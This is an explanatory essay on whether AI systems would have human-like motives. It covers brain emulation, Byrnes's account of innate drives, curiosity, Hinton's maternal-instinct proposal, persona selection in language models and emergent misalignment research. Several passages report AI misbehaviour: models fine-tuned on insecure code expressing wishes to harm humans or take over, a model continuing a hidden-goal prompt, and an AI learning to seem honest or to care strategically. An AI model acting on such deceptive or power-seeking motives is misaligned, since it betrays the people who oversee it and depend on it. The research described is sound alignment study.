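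The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was one of several AI successes in mathematics. Williams lists OpenAI's solution of a well-known geometry problem in May, its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids in September, and its release of several hundred results at once in October. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes how Claude took eleven days to translate the existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Unlike that translation, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis required new ideas. It also came much sooner than expected. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might arrive in 2050.

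Nobody decoded a brain to build Claude, so claim B is false if it means that an AI needs a decoded brain to do original work at the top of a very difficult field. But the claim as stated is about superintelligence, and success in one field cannot settle that. Mathematics suits present training methods unusually well because a program can check a proof and reward the model only when the proof is valid. Williams warns that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and code. A model might solve the hardest problems in the world and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods to work for anything people can definitely test, including the work of improving AI.

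A defender of claim B can therefore point to abilities that are hard to test, such as political judgement or good taste in fiction. But they would have to explain what in the brain makes these abilities possible and why engineers could reproduce it only by decoding the brain, and nobody has done so. Language models did learn from human writing, but training them this way does not require knowing how the writers' brains work.

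Bostrom used the same problem in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he imagined an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it. The actual proof involved nothing like this. That is mildly reassuring about present models, but it is little evidence about Bostrom's scenario, in which nobody could stop the superintelligence.

### Copying a brain

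One route to AI is brain emulation, where claim B holds almost by definition because the product is a copy of a brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which produces the same outputs as the original, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on a woman's diary may reproduce her style and opinions, but if a friend asks about a childhood holiday she never wrote about, it will probably invent one. An emulation of her brain would recall the holiday or report that it had forgotten.

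The work has several steps:

1. Researchers record the activity of neurons in a living animal, and stimulate or silence some of them to see how the others respond.
2. After the animal's death they fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and scan each slice with an electron microscope.
3. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses where neurons meet. People correct its mistakes. The finished wiring map is a connectome.
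4. Modellers give each neuron an equation and each connection a strength, and adjust them to match the recordings.
5. They run the model, connect it to a real or simulated body, and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

One of the simplest equations for a neuron is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" model:

τ × d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*₀) + *RI*

The neuron's voltage *V* leaks back towards a resting level *V*₀, while incoming current *I* pushes it up. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. The constant τ determines how quickly the voltage responds to current, and *R* determines how strongly.

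Whether emulating a brain amounts to reverse-engineering it depends on how much the modellers have to understand. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, objected to Allen that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. Allen had already argued that even a perfect scan is useless to someone who doesn't know how the parts behave. They can both be right, because modellers must know what each kind of cell does but might never learn how the cells together produce a thought or a wish.

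Progress so far varies enormously with brain size. The table combines the findings of Zanichelli and colleagues with neuron counts from their web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, and from two other sources. The worm's count of 302 neurons comes from The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026), and the count of 166,700 for the fly's whole central nervous system comes from Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026).

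| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About ten complete maps | Reproduce some behaviours in a simulated body |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain; 166,700 with the nerve cord | The female brain and the male central nervous system | Predict the activity of circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | Detailed models of patches of cortex |
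| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | Simplified neurons at nearly human scale, without a real person's wiring |

Biologists published the worm's wiring map, or connectome, in 1986, yet Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* describes more than 25 years of attempts to simulate the worm with little success. The map shows which neurons connect, but not reliably how strongly one affects another. Recordings of neural activity could fill that gap, but the best ones cover only about half of the worm's neurons at a time, and nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons individually and simultaneously.

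In March 2026 Andregg, the head of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, claimed to have got much further with the fly. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) reported "91% behavior accuracy" from a model that used only four things: the wiring, connection strengths estimated by counting synapses, a list of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and the integrate-and-fire equation. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was more modest and called the fly a work in progress.

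A virtual fly that walks realistically is poor evidence that a fly's brain has been uploaded. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* describes a network built on a worm's wiring that could also drive a virtual fly's body, so lifelike movement does not show that a model has captured the fly's brain. After the release of the male fly's connectome, hobbyists had virtual flies playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) wrote, "We have not uploaded flies." He found that most of these demonstrations did not run the full loop from sensation to movement, and that the Beat Saber fly could play only the one track it had trained on.

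Mammal brains are much harder to map and record. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion to map. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million to scan and another $7–21 billion for people to check. AI is making the checking much cheaper. Recording neural activity is harder to improve, because a microscope can spend years scanning dead tissue but has to capture a living brain's activity as it happens. Researchers can follow about a million neurons in a mouse, around 1 per cent of the total.

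Tomasik wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* that AI would overlap more with neuroscience if brain emulation arrived before other kinds of AI. Other kinds of AI came first. An emulated human might still matter later, perhaps as a trusted adviser, but at the current rate of progress other methods are likely to produce superintelligence first.

### What an emulation would want

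An accurate emulation of a person, such as Bostrom's devoted mother, would begin with that person's motives. Edge's essay on AI values disputes this, arguing that a brain's emotional centres work on signals from a human body, so a machine that reproduced them would need a long evolution of its own before it had real desires. But an emulation would start with the desires that evolution and a lifetime had already produced. The essay is right that the copy would need some kind of body, or a convincing simulation of one, because a brain that kept signalling hunger and never received food would fare badly.

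Accuracy is the harder condition, and models are worst at capturing parts of the brain that matter for motivation. Hunger, mood and attachment depend heavily on hormones and on neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Zanichelli and colleagues report that most models omit neuromodulation and that researchers can track only a small fraction of the signals involved. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science fiction writer Naam asks whether a simulated brain could take an antidepressant or get drunk on virtual wine. He believes uploading is possible but expects the first uploads to behave "not-quite-right", perhaps with a personality disorder or a fault too subtle for anyone to notice. Such an upload might reason well enough to pass its tests and still lack some of the original person's restraint.

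Even a perfect copy would live in circumstances that no human motive evolved to handle. A man might have a thousand copies who all love the same wife and remember buying the same house. Their interests would conflict because their motives would be identical. Backups might make some copies careless about danger, while others would see a backup as a different person and still fear deletion. Whoever paid for the computers would decide which copies to run, and would probably favour those that worked hard and did not complain.

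Speed would change emulations' relations with everyone else. A copy running a thousand times faster than a brain would live through almost three years in a day, and would wait nearly three hours for a friend to finish a ten-second reply. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* regards an emulated human as mostly aligned with human interests, but warns of an extreme combination of great power and disconnection from humanity. People behave decently partly because they live among equals who can help, shame or punish them. An emulation that had outpaced everyone it knew would no longer live among equals, though it would keep the motives that developed in that setting.

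Engineers could try to remove ambition or the fear of death from a copied brain, but the edits could have side effects because the brain uses the same chemicals for many purposes. For example, drugs that imitate dopamine can help patients with Parkinson's disease move more easily, but some patients who take them also begin to gamble compulsively. Reducing a copy's ambition might make it listless or change something that nobody thought to test.

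### Borrowing part of the brain

Engineers could also copy only part of the brain. Research on emulation reveals how particular circuits work, and a company could use one of them in a product long before anyone could copy a whole brain. In the Slate Star Codex essay, Scott Alexander asked whether motives would come along with the borrowed part. He suggested that an engineer would see a network that recognises dogs as a tool, and would expect the wish to find dogs to be programmed separately. A biologist would point out that the brain does not separate these functions so neatly. The frontal lobes, which people associate with planning and the will, probably evolved from areas that handled sensation in fish. If a network does what the visual cortex does for the same reasons, rather than merely matching its performance as a sports car matches a cheetah's speed, a few changes might turn it into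 something with brain-like desires.

Each view has proved partly right. In today's agents one network both interprets a situation and chooses what to do, much as the biologist would expect, but engineers achieved this through more training, not by copying the brain's emotional centres. Image recognisers with layers like those of the visual cortex have shown no drives. Copying a part of the brain that learns or perceives does not seem to bring drives with it, and the danger lies in copying the parts that steer behaviour before anyone understands them. A team might copy a circuit because it makes a system learn faster, and discover only later that the same circuit makes people care about rank. If the team had left out whatever produces shame and sympathy, the system would have that ambition without the feelings that usually restrain it.

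Alexander was more hopeful. People want sex without subordinating everything else to it, so an AI with a human-like motivational system might want paperclips in the same moderate way and never become a maximiser. Building such an AI would require copying whatever keeps human desires in balance, and he admitted he did not really understand how the human system works.

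## Where mammalian drives come from and whether a brain-like AI would have them

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks every motive a mammal has originates in less than a tenth of its brain. If he is right, engineers could copy the rest without copying hunger, jealousy or kindness, but they would then have to choose the machine's motives themselves.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

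Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems according to whether they learn from scratch. The learning subsystem does, and he thinks it makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain, including the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and most of the striatum. Genes give it a layout and learning rules but no knowledge of the world. Its first outputs are useless and may only make a newborn twitch, but with experience it builds up skills, plans and a model of the world. The steering subsystem is the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes wire it in detail to suit the species, and it changes much less during life.

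The steering part handles reflexes, such as goosebumps in the cold. It also sends reward signals to the learning part, and Byrnes uses "innate drives" to mean the things that trigger those rewards. When an animal runs short of food, for example, the steering part produces a feeling of hunger, lowers fertility and sensitivity to pain, and begins to reward the cortex for getting food. Byrnes thinks different rewards explain why similar learning machinery makes squirrels good at burying nuts and people good at getting on with colleagues. In the same way, one learning program can master chess or Go, depending on what its makers reward.

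The steering part needs its own sensory processing. An expanding dark shape overhead often means a bird of prey, and mice run from it without learning to. Genes could not build that reflex out of the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its own patterns and nothing fixes in advance which neurons will come to represent a bird. But mice, like people, have a second visual system in the brainstem, the superior colliculus, and its wiring is mostly inborn.

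Several findings fit this division. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, cited in an Asterisk essay, found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes would expect to find detailed evolved instructions. Other laboratories have traced particular social motives to circuits in the mouse hypothalamus. One circuit makes isolation unpleasant, which prompts a mouse to seek company, and another helps to control mating. In his *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes adds that researchers have been as successful in finding hypothalamic cells for parenting as for aggression. The rodent research doesn't support the common tendency to credit kinder motives to reason and only baser ones to instinct.

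None of this shows that the cortex starts out blank, because a region with few types of cell could still contain a great deal of inborn wiring. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker believe the cortex has such wiring, and other researchers compare a newborn's cortex to a network that evolution has already trained. If they are right, an AI built by copying only the cortex's learning rules would be less capable than Byrnes expects, and copying the inborn wiring might also give the AI some human preferences.

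Byrnes's scheme also resembles the "triune brain", a discredited theory from the 1960s, but he rejects its claim that evolution added a layer for emotion and then a layer for reason on top of a reptile's brain. He thinks the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had simple versions of both parts of his scheme. Fruit flies may have something similar, since about 20 kinds of dopamine cell send signals to separate compartments of the mushroom body, where a fly learns associations.

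### Whether a cortex alone would want anything

The brain researcher Jeff Hawkins describes the brain similarly in his book *A Thousand Brains*. He argues that the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns a model of the world that "by itself has no goals or values", and that greed and the urge to survive come from older regions. He wants to rebuild the neocortex without those regions, so he sees little danger in the work.

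Byrnes agrees with the premise and gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go without being given the rules. If its designers set every reward to zero, it would make random moves forever and never develop a goal such as fighting for justice. But a model of the world without goals does nothing by itself, like a map, and nobody plans to stop at building one. Hawkins accepts that future machines will also have something to steer them but says little about how to design it. Byrnes thinks the machines' safety depends mainly on that design.

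Byrnes also finds a contradiction in the book. Hawkins identifies people's true selves with the neocortex and describes them as "trapped" in a body controlled by an "ignorant brute", but Byrnes objects that a neocortex without goals could not aspire to anything better. According to Byrnes, a scientist's desire to understand the universe starts in the same small brain regions as the desire to eat.

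Their shared premise fits a cortex better than a language model. A network that has only learned to predict text also has no reward signal, but it can still act out a character who wants things.

### Which drives a builder would need

Byrnes sorts the drives that somebody might give a brain-like AI into three groups:

- Drives that general intelligence may need. Curiosity is his main candidate. Another is an inborn tendency to attend to human speech and activity, because a machine with nothing but curiosity might spend its life finding patterns in the shapes of clouds.
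- Other human drives, such as those behind kindness to friends, guilt, loyalty, jealousy, disgust, hunger and the fear of spiders.
- Drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance, to invent a better solar cell or to do whatever a supervisor wants.

His evidence that intelligence does not need kindness comes from people. High-functioning sociopaths can master science and technology and carry out elaborate plans, though they seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. A patient known as SM, who is missing her amygdala, has almost no negative social emotions but is still generally intelligent. These cases show that a mind can do without some social drives, but not that it could do without all of them, since even sociopaths take some interest in other people, if only to manipulate them. Railton's argument that moral and general learning depend on each other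 is another reason for doubt.

Byrnes expects builders to leave kindness out. A team racing to make a capable AI needs the learning part and whatever drives make learning work. It does not need sympathy, and nobody yet knows how the brain produces it, so the team will put that off. The team still has to reward something, and if it wants to make money, the obvious choice is increases in its bank balance. This will work well while the AI is weak, but later the AI may find that it can also raise the balance by taking out loans or hacking the bank. Byrnes concludes that brain-like AIs will by default have motives radically unlike those of any human or animal, with no concern for human welfare.

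Byrnes therefore accepts part of claim B. He thinks somebody must work out how the brain learns, but need not understand most of the steering part. He rejects claim A, except in the case of curiosity.

Byrnes's prediction of alien motives applies only to AI that learns the way he thinks the brain does. He doubts that language models will become fully general, because they learn mostly by imitation and, he argues, cannot figure things out far beyond what humans already know. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is evidence against the general form of that argument. Byrnes's own test is broader. An AI would have to found a company and, over several years, build it up to a billion dollars of annual revenue with no human help. If language models or their successors can do that, the first superintelligence may have learned from human text before anybody rewarded it for anything, and Byrnes's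 reason for expecting alien motives would be weaker.

### Whether curiosity has to be built in

Byrnes's case for curiosity draws on attempts to teach programs the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A player has to climb ladders, jump gaps and avoid a skull before earning any points. Programs that learned only from the score got almost nowhere, because random moves hardly ever earned anything. Researchers made progress by adding a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations:

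total reward = game points + β × novelty

Here β sets the weight of novelty relative to points. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to need a similar bonus early in training, when it knows nothing about the world and cannot tell what is worth finding out. He thinks its makers could probably switch the bonus off later. An experienced AI that wanted to invent a solar cell would look for surprises anyway, because it would have learned that they often help.

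In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would not need to feel curious. An agent can instead estimate how much a piece of information would help it, a quantity called the value of information. They argue that people overlook this option because they wrongly assume an agent must either delight in discovery or have no interest in it.

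Suppose an AI can mine one of two sites. Site A is certain to yield 10 tonnes of ore. Site B has a 1/4 chance of yielding 30 tonnes and otherwise yields nothing, so it averages 7.5 tonnes. Without more information, the AI should choose A. If a survey revealed what B contains, the AI could mine B when the ore is there and A when it isn't, for an average of (1/4 × 30) + (3/4 × 10) = 15 tonnes. That is 5 tonnes more than it would get without the survey. The AI should therefore order the survey if it takes resources worth less than 5 tonnes of ore, even if the AI has no interest in geology.

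The value of some discoveries, such as treasure under an oddly coloured patch of soil, is harder to estimate in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI could study past cases in which idle investigation paid off and adopt a policy based on them. It might always investigate strange squawking noises, but dig up odd patches of soil only when digging is easy. They think this would work better than human curiosity, which formed long before science and leaves many students bored by the mathematics of lightning. An AI that already had such a policy would gain nothing by learning to enjoy it, just as a person would not get better at shopping by taking a pill that made them enjoy opening car doors.

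Much of this dispute arises because the two sides describe different stages of learning. The calculation about the mine requires the figure of 1/4, and a system that has just begun to learn has no such figures. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a mind that already knows a great deal, while Byrnes describes how it might get there, and he agrees that curiosity can later become only a means to an end. They still disagree about whether an early drive would last. Yudkowsky and Soares expect many AIs to replace it with something more efficient. But they concede that if its makers reward an AI early on for exploring, it might develop exploratory instincts of its own, which they think would look unlike human curiosity.

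Language models can learn a great deal without an early curiosity bonus because they are pretrained on a vast supply of text from curious people who have already done the exploring. Byrnes's argument is stronger for a machine that has to find its own experience, as an infant does.

### How an inborn circuit could respond to a sad friend

Curiosity is fairly easy to write into a program because software can measure novelty, but kindness is much harder. Hunger has a simple trigger, since the body can signal directly to the hypothalamus that it is short of fuel, but no organ senses that a friend is sad. People have to learn the concepts "friend" and "sad", and the cortex stores them in patterns that differ from one brain to the next. Byrnes compares these patterns to unlabelled entries in an enormous database, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". The steering part of the brain has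 no way to look up what the entries mean, yet a message that a friend has lost her job can bring a person to tears.

Byrnes proposes that the brain solves this problem by prediction. For a sad friend, it might work roughly as follows:

1. An inborn circuit reacts to a simple cue. The sound of crying, for instance, makes a child tense.
2. A group of cells that Byrnes calls a thought assessor receives signals from many parts of the learning subsystem and tries to predict that reaction. He expects to find most assessors in and around the striatum.
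3. When a signal helps the assessor to predict correctly, its connection to the assessor stays. Connections that don't help grow weaker.
4. Eventually a thought is enough. Reading that a friend is in tears activates patterns that have accompanied distress before, the assessor predicts tension, and the steering part responds to that prediction with a reaction and a reward or punishment.

The steering part only has to receive forecasts of its own reactions, so it never has to represent a friend. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of assessors, for reactions such as goosebumps, flight and laughter. Babies laugh when they sense slight danger but are basically safe, as in tickling or peekaboo. A laughter assessor could later learn to respond to the milder threats in an awkward conversation or a joke.

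Songbirds give this idea some support. According to Asterisk, a young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times, while its dopamine cells respond to whether each note comes closer to the remembered one. The remembered song is learned, so an inborn reward system can evidently use learned content. But comparing a sound with a memory is far simpler than recognising grief.

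Being sad and thinking about someone else's sadness probably involve similar brain activity, so the circuit must also somehow register whose sadness it is. Byrnes believes that people have inborn detectors for faces, ways of walking, voices and gentle touch that help the brain recognise when it is dealing with another person. The essay in Asterisk, though enthusiastic, describes his account of particular social instincts as incomplete and says that testing it would probably take very large brain-mapping projects.

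### Mammalian values as a starting point

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, propose basing an AI's values on those people share with other mammals. They informally divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition and several thousand years of culture. Engineers would supply the mammalian values, and the AI could work out the rest by observing people and studying their books and films. Sarma and Hay draw their list of mammalian values from the neuroscientists Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who described seven emotional systems common to mammals.

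| System | What it does | Where it is, in part |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking | Drives exploration and supports the other systems | Dopamine circuits, including the nucleus accumbens |
| Rage | Directs attacks at particular threats | Amygdala, hypothalamus, periaqueductal gray |
| Fear | Makes an animal freeze, then often flee | Amygdala, hypothalamus, periaqueductal gray |
| Lust | Drives courtship and mating | Hypothalamus |
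| Care | Produces tenderness, especially towards young | Hypothalamus, oxytocin system |
| Panic/grief | Makes separation from others painful | Periaqueductal gray, septal area, anterior cingulate |
| Play | Builds friendships and survival skills | Less certain; includes part of the thalamus |

Their AI would learn by inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with a person's behaviour and infers what that person must value. In one version, the AI uses Bayes' rule:

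P(values | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | values) × P(values)

The last term is what the AI assumes before it has observed anyone, and the mammalian list would help to fill it in. Sarma and Hay imagine a household robot that cooks the family pet because it notices how nutritious the pet is, and nobody gave it any understanding of what the pet means to the family. Suppose this robot sees the family feed a dog every day. People feed both pets and livestock, so if the observation fits both explanations equally well, the robot's starting assumption decides between them. If the robot began by thinking the dog was nine times as likely to be a companion as food, it would be 90 per cent sure that the dog was a companion. With a good starting assumption, it could learn from fewer observations and make fewer disastrous mistakes while learning.

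The proposal does not settle whether the AI would have mammalian values itself or only assume that people have them, as a nurse can know that a child is afraid of needles without sharing the fear. If the AI only assumes that people have the seven systems, it needs no emotions, but something else must motivate it to act on what people value. If the systems become its own values, it acquires rage and panic along with care.

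Sarma and Hay also describe the systems in words, not as circuits that an engineer could build. For example, they describe care as tenderness towards loved ones but do not explain how a machine would recognise a loved one. Copying only the older brain regions might not be enough, because Panksepp's systems for rage and fear include the amygdala and his system for grief includes a region of cortex, and Byrnes assigns both regions to the learning part. Byrnes could reply that thought assessors operate in these regions, but an engineer would then have to reproduce the learning that connects them to the hypothalamus. Sarma and Hay acknowledge that they left out many details and the disputes among neuroscientists.

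### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton wants AI to have something like the care system. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that people should not expect to dominate smart AI agents, which he said would seek survival and control. He knew of only one case of a less intelligent being that controlled a more intelligent one, "a mother being controlled by her baby" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He therefore urged companies to give AI maternal instincts.

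Hinton also gave a reason to think the instinct would last. He said most such AI mothers would not want to remove it "because they don't want us to die". This is Omohundro's argument that an agent protects its goals, applied to a goal that people would like to keep. The argument doesn't explain how to give an AI that goal, and Entrepreneur reported that Hinton did not know how to do so technically.

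According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, Hinton was still saying in Toronto in 2026 that people need to make AIs "care more about us than they do about themselves", a proposal he called "the best I can do here, so far". He did not think developers had managed to do this. In September, he said that the main concern of present AIs was to achieve whatever goal people gave them, as Ma (2026) reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*.

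Babies influence their mothers through cries and faces, to which the mothers' brains respond partly by instinct. Byrnes's work suggests that Hinton's proposal would require an AI to have an equivalent response to people of all ages, even when it was only thinking about them. Comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts, as proposed in Asterisk, might turn Hinton's idea into a research programme.

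The philosopher Paul Thagard thinks the proposal fails for a more basic reason. According to TechCentral.ie's summary, he argues that maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack, so a machine could at best simulate caring.

McClelland notes in *Robotic Alloparenting* (2016) that many kinds of animals look after young that are not their own, so an animal can care for young without having given birth to them. This answers only part of Thagard's objection, because those animals still have hormones and nerve cells. Worker honeybees, whose brains and bodies are very unlike a mammal's, also feed their queen's larvae. They are a harder case for Thagard because they show that caring behaviour does not need a mammal's biology, though they do not show that it can do without biology altogether.

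It also matters what the chemicals do. One thing a hormone can do is make a cell respond more strongly to a signal, and a program can imitate that with a number:

response = (1 + *k* × *h*) × signal

Here *h* is the level of a simulated hormone and *k* is the strength of its effect. If *k* is 2, a cry with a signal of 1 produces a response of 1 when *h* is zero and 3 when *h* is 1. Byrnes makes a similar reply to people who think that intelligence requires hormones, saying that engineers could write "virtual hormonal signals". Real hormones have many more effects than this, and the state of brain emulation shows that researchers are far from reproducing them all. But this is a practical obstacle and does not show that only chemistry could produce those effects.

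Thagard could answer that simulating a hormone doesn't produce love, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet. He may be right if love requires feeling, but an AI that reliably protected people would serve Hinton's purpose even if it felt nothing.

The word "reliably" suggests a better objection, which does not depend on chemistry. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* summarises a reply by writers who agree with Thagard but think the problem is not merely biochemical. They argue that simulated emotions, unlike real care, are often strategic. TechCentral.ie similarly warns that simulated care offers no guarantee once incentives change. An AI might look after people because their welfare is one of its final goals, or because appearing to care earns it rewards. An AI with either motive could behave identically throughout training, and knowing that it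 runs on silicon does not help anyone tell which motive it has.

### Sympathy and approval as rewards

Byrnes describes a mechanism in more detail than Hinton does. In notes from 2026, he considers giving a brain-like AI versions of two rewards that he thinks people have, though he would leave out spite. A sympathy reward makes it pleasant when others are happy and unpleasant when they suffer. An approval reward makes it pleasant when others think well of you. People can also imagine approval, even from a cartoon character, and Byrnes thinks the approval reward develops into pride and principle in this way.

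To build these rewards, engineers would have to make sure that the AI had concepts for human emotions and used them when it thought about people. Software outside the learned network would also have to detect those thoughts to send a reward, which is the same problem as in the sad friend example. Byrnes leans towards solving it with interpretability, the study of what the patterns inside a network represent, but warns that a brain-like AI would have millions of such patterns and would keep changing them as it learned. A label that correctly marked sadness last month might be wrong today, and a company that kept pausing its AI to check could fall behind competitors.

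The AI would also have to apply its sympathy to the right things. It might leave out some people and care no more about them than humans care about bacteria, or it might extend sympathy too widely and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Humans also disagree about what deserves sympathy, and a person can change their mind about whether bees matter after reading a blog post.

Even sympathy that applied to the right beings could lead to a bad result. An AI that only wanted people to feel good might keep them on heroin drips. Byrnes hopes that approval would prevent this by making the AI proud of respecting what people want. But an AI can win approval by seeming honest, and he expects it to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because seeming honest affects people's reactions more immediately.

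Byrnes would therefore try to make the AI honest indirectly. Someone who loves the taste of wine tends to admire wine experts and may then take pride in becoming one. Byrnes thinks that an AI with an inborn dislike of being confused might similarly come to admire clear thinking and take pride in explaining things truthfully. He believes his own scruples about honesty arose this way. He admits that the approach is convoluted and that nobody who knew AI but had never met a human would propose it.

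Byrnes considered at length whether such pride would survive in an AI that no longer had any chance of getting caught. He concluded that it could, but only if its makers set up the rewards in the right way. He also does not know how strong the rewards should be. A very weak sympathy reward would have no effect and a very strong one would overwhelm everything else, so he reasons that a workable range must lie somewhere between. He would most like such an AI to study the dangers of superintelligence and tell people what it finds. He expects that plan to fail, but thinks the others he knows of are worse.

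## What language models take over from human text, and what reward training adds

Byrnes would have to build sympathy and pride into a machine one reward at a time. Language models already imitate both passably because people who felt them wrote the training text, even though no engineer designed a circuit for either. How far models inherit these motivations depends on whether the imitation guides their actions and whether it persists as developers rely more on reward.

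### From predicting people to playing a character

A network that predicts stories well has to model what the characters want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story completed by a version of Claude that had only been pretrained. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, the network has to represent that Linda and David both want the job and that Linda doesn't know David does.

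Marks, Lindsey and Olah work at Anthropic, and they credit the underlying idea to earlier writers. They describe how a text predictor becomes an assistant:

1. In pretraining, the network learns to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AIs.
2. Developers give it a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, and it predicts what the Assistant would say next.
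3. Post-training changes the network's picture of the Assistant. Each answer that developers reinforce is evidence about what sort of character would give it, and the network shifts towards characters of that sort.
4. The Assistant's traits then largely determine how the finished product behaves.

On this account, we can sensibly ask what the Assistant wants, just as we can ask what Hamlet wants but not what the paper he is printed on wants.

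Some odd behaviour fits the account well. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro expressed panic while playing Pokémon and reasoned worse when it did. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that directly rewards emotional outbursts, and panic made Gemini play worse, so the behaviour more likely comes from imitating people than from reward.

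The network also imitates AIs from stories. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips". No stage of its training would plausibly have rewarded an interest in paperclips. But so many people have written about the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI without human motives, that language models can imitate it.

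An AI could also pick up resentment from human text. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that AIs will take revenge for unpaid work, but Marks and colleagues consider it possible, since a network that models the Assistant as a person might predict that the Assistant would hold a grudge if mistreated. They recommend treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does.

The account is hard to test from behaviour alone. Models sometimes make mistakes that few people would make, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues compare this to an author who gets a fact wrong and so writes a character who makes the same error. The explanation is reasonable, but it means that human-like behaviour supports the theory, while behaviour unlike a human's is put down to poor execution rather than counted against it.

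Evidence from inside the networks leaves less room for interpretation. When a network reads about sarcastic or secretive people, certain patterns of activity represent those traits. If researchers strengthen the same patterns in the Assistant, it becomes sarcastic or secretive too. One study found an internal direction, the "Assistant Axis", that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful professional people. Marks and colleagues warn that patterns left over from pretraining may be easier to recognise than new ones, which would make models seem to inherit more than they do.

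### Insecure code and a change of character

If each training example is evidence about a character, teaching a model one bad habit might change its whole personality. Jan Betley and colleagues found such an effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models (trained them further) on a small, specialised set of examples in which the Assistant answered coding requests with code that contained security flaws. Afterwards, the models behaved badly on questions unrelated to code, and some expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world.

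According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect Betley's team found was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a coding model from the Qwen family. It did not arise in controls where the code was secure or where the examples presented insecure code as educational. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) stresses that the educational version used nearly identical code. Its examples implied that the Assistant was helping with a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

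Developers can use "inoculation prompting" to prevent training on insecure code from making a model broadly misaligned. They rewrite the user's request so that it openly asks for insecure code, then train on the same answers. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, rather than to bully as praise for real bullying would.

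The reasoning resembles Bayes' rule:

odds of a malicious character after *n* examples = starting odds × *r*ⁿ

Here *r* is how many times more likely a malicious character is than an honest one to give the answer in each example. If the odds of a malicious character against an honest one start at 1 to 999 and *r* is 2 (both numbers are invented), ten examples raise the odds to 1,024 to 999, making a malicious character slightly more likely. If the user asks for insecure code, both characters would supply it, so *r* is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 999 however many examples follow. Marks and colleagues doubt that real fine-tuning matches this calculation exactly, because networks also learn new things during it.

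Several experiments in 2026 looked for the malicious character inside the network. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small group of activity patterns common to four unrelated kinds of bad training data. The model already contains these patterns before fine-tuning. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding them to a model with no bad training raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. Spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects made the misalignment worse. This fits the idea of a malicious character, because someone who cheats in several unrelated matters is more likely to be dishonest in general than someone who cheats in one.

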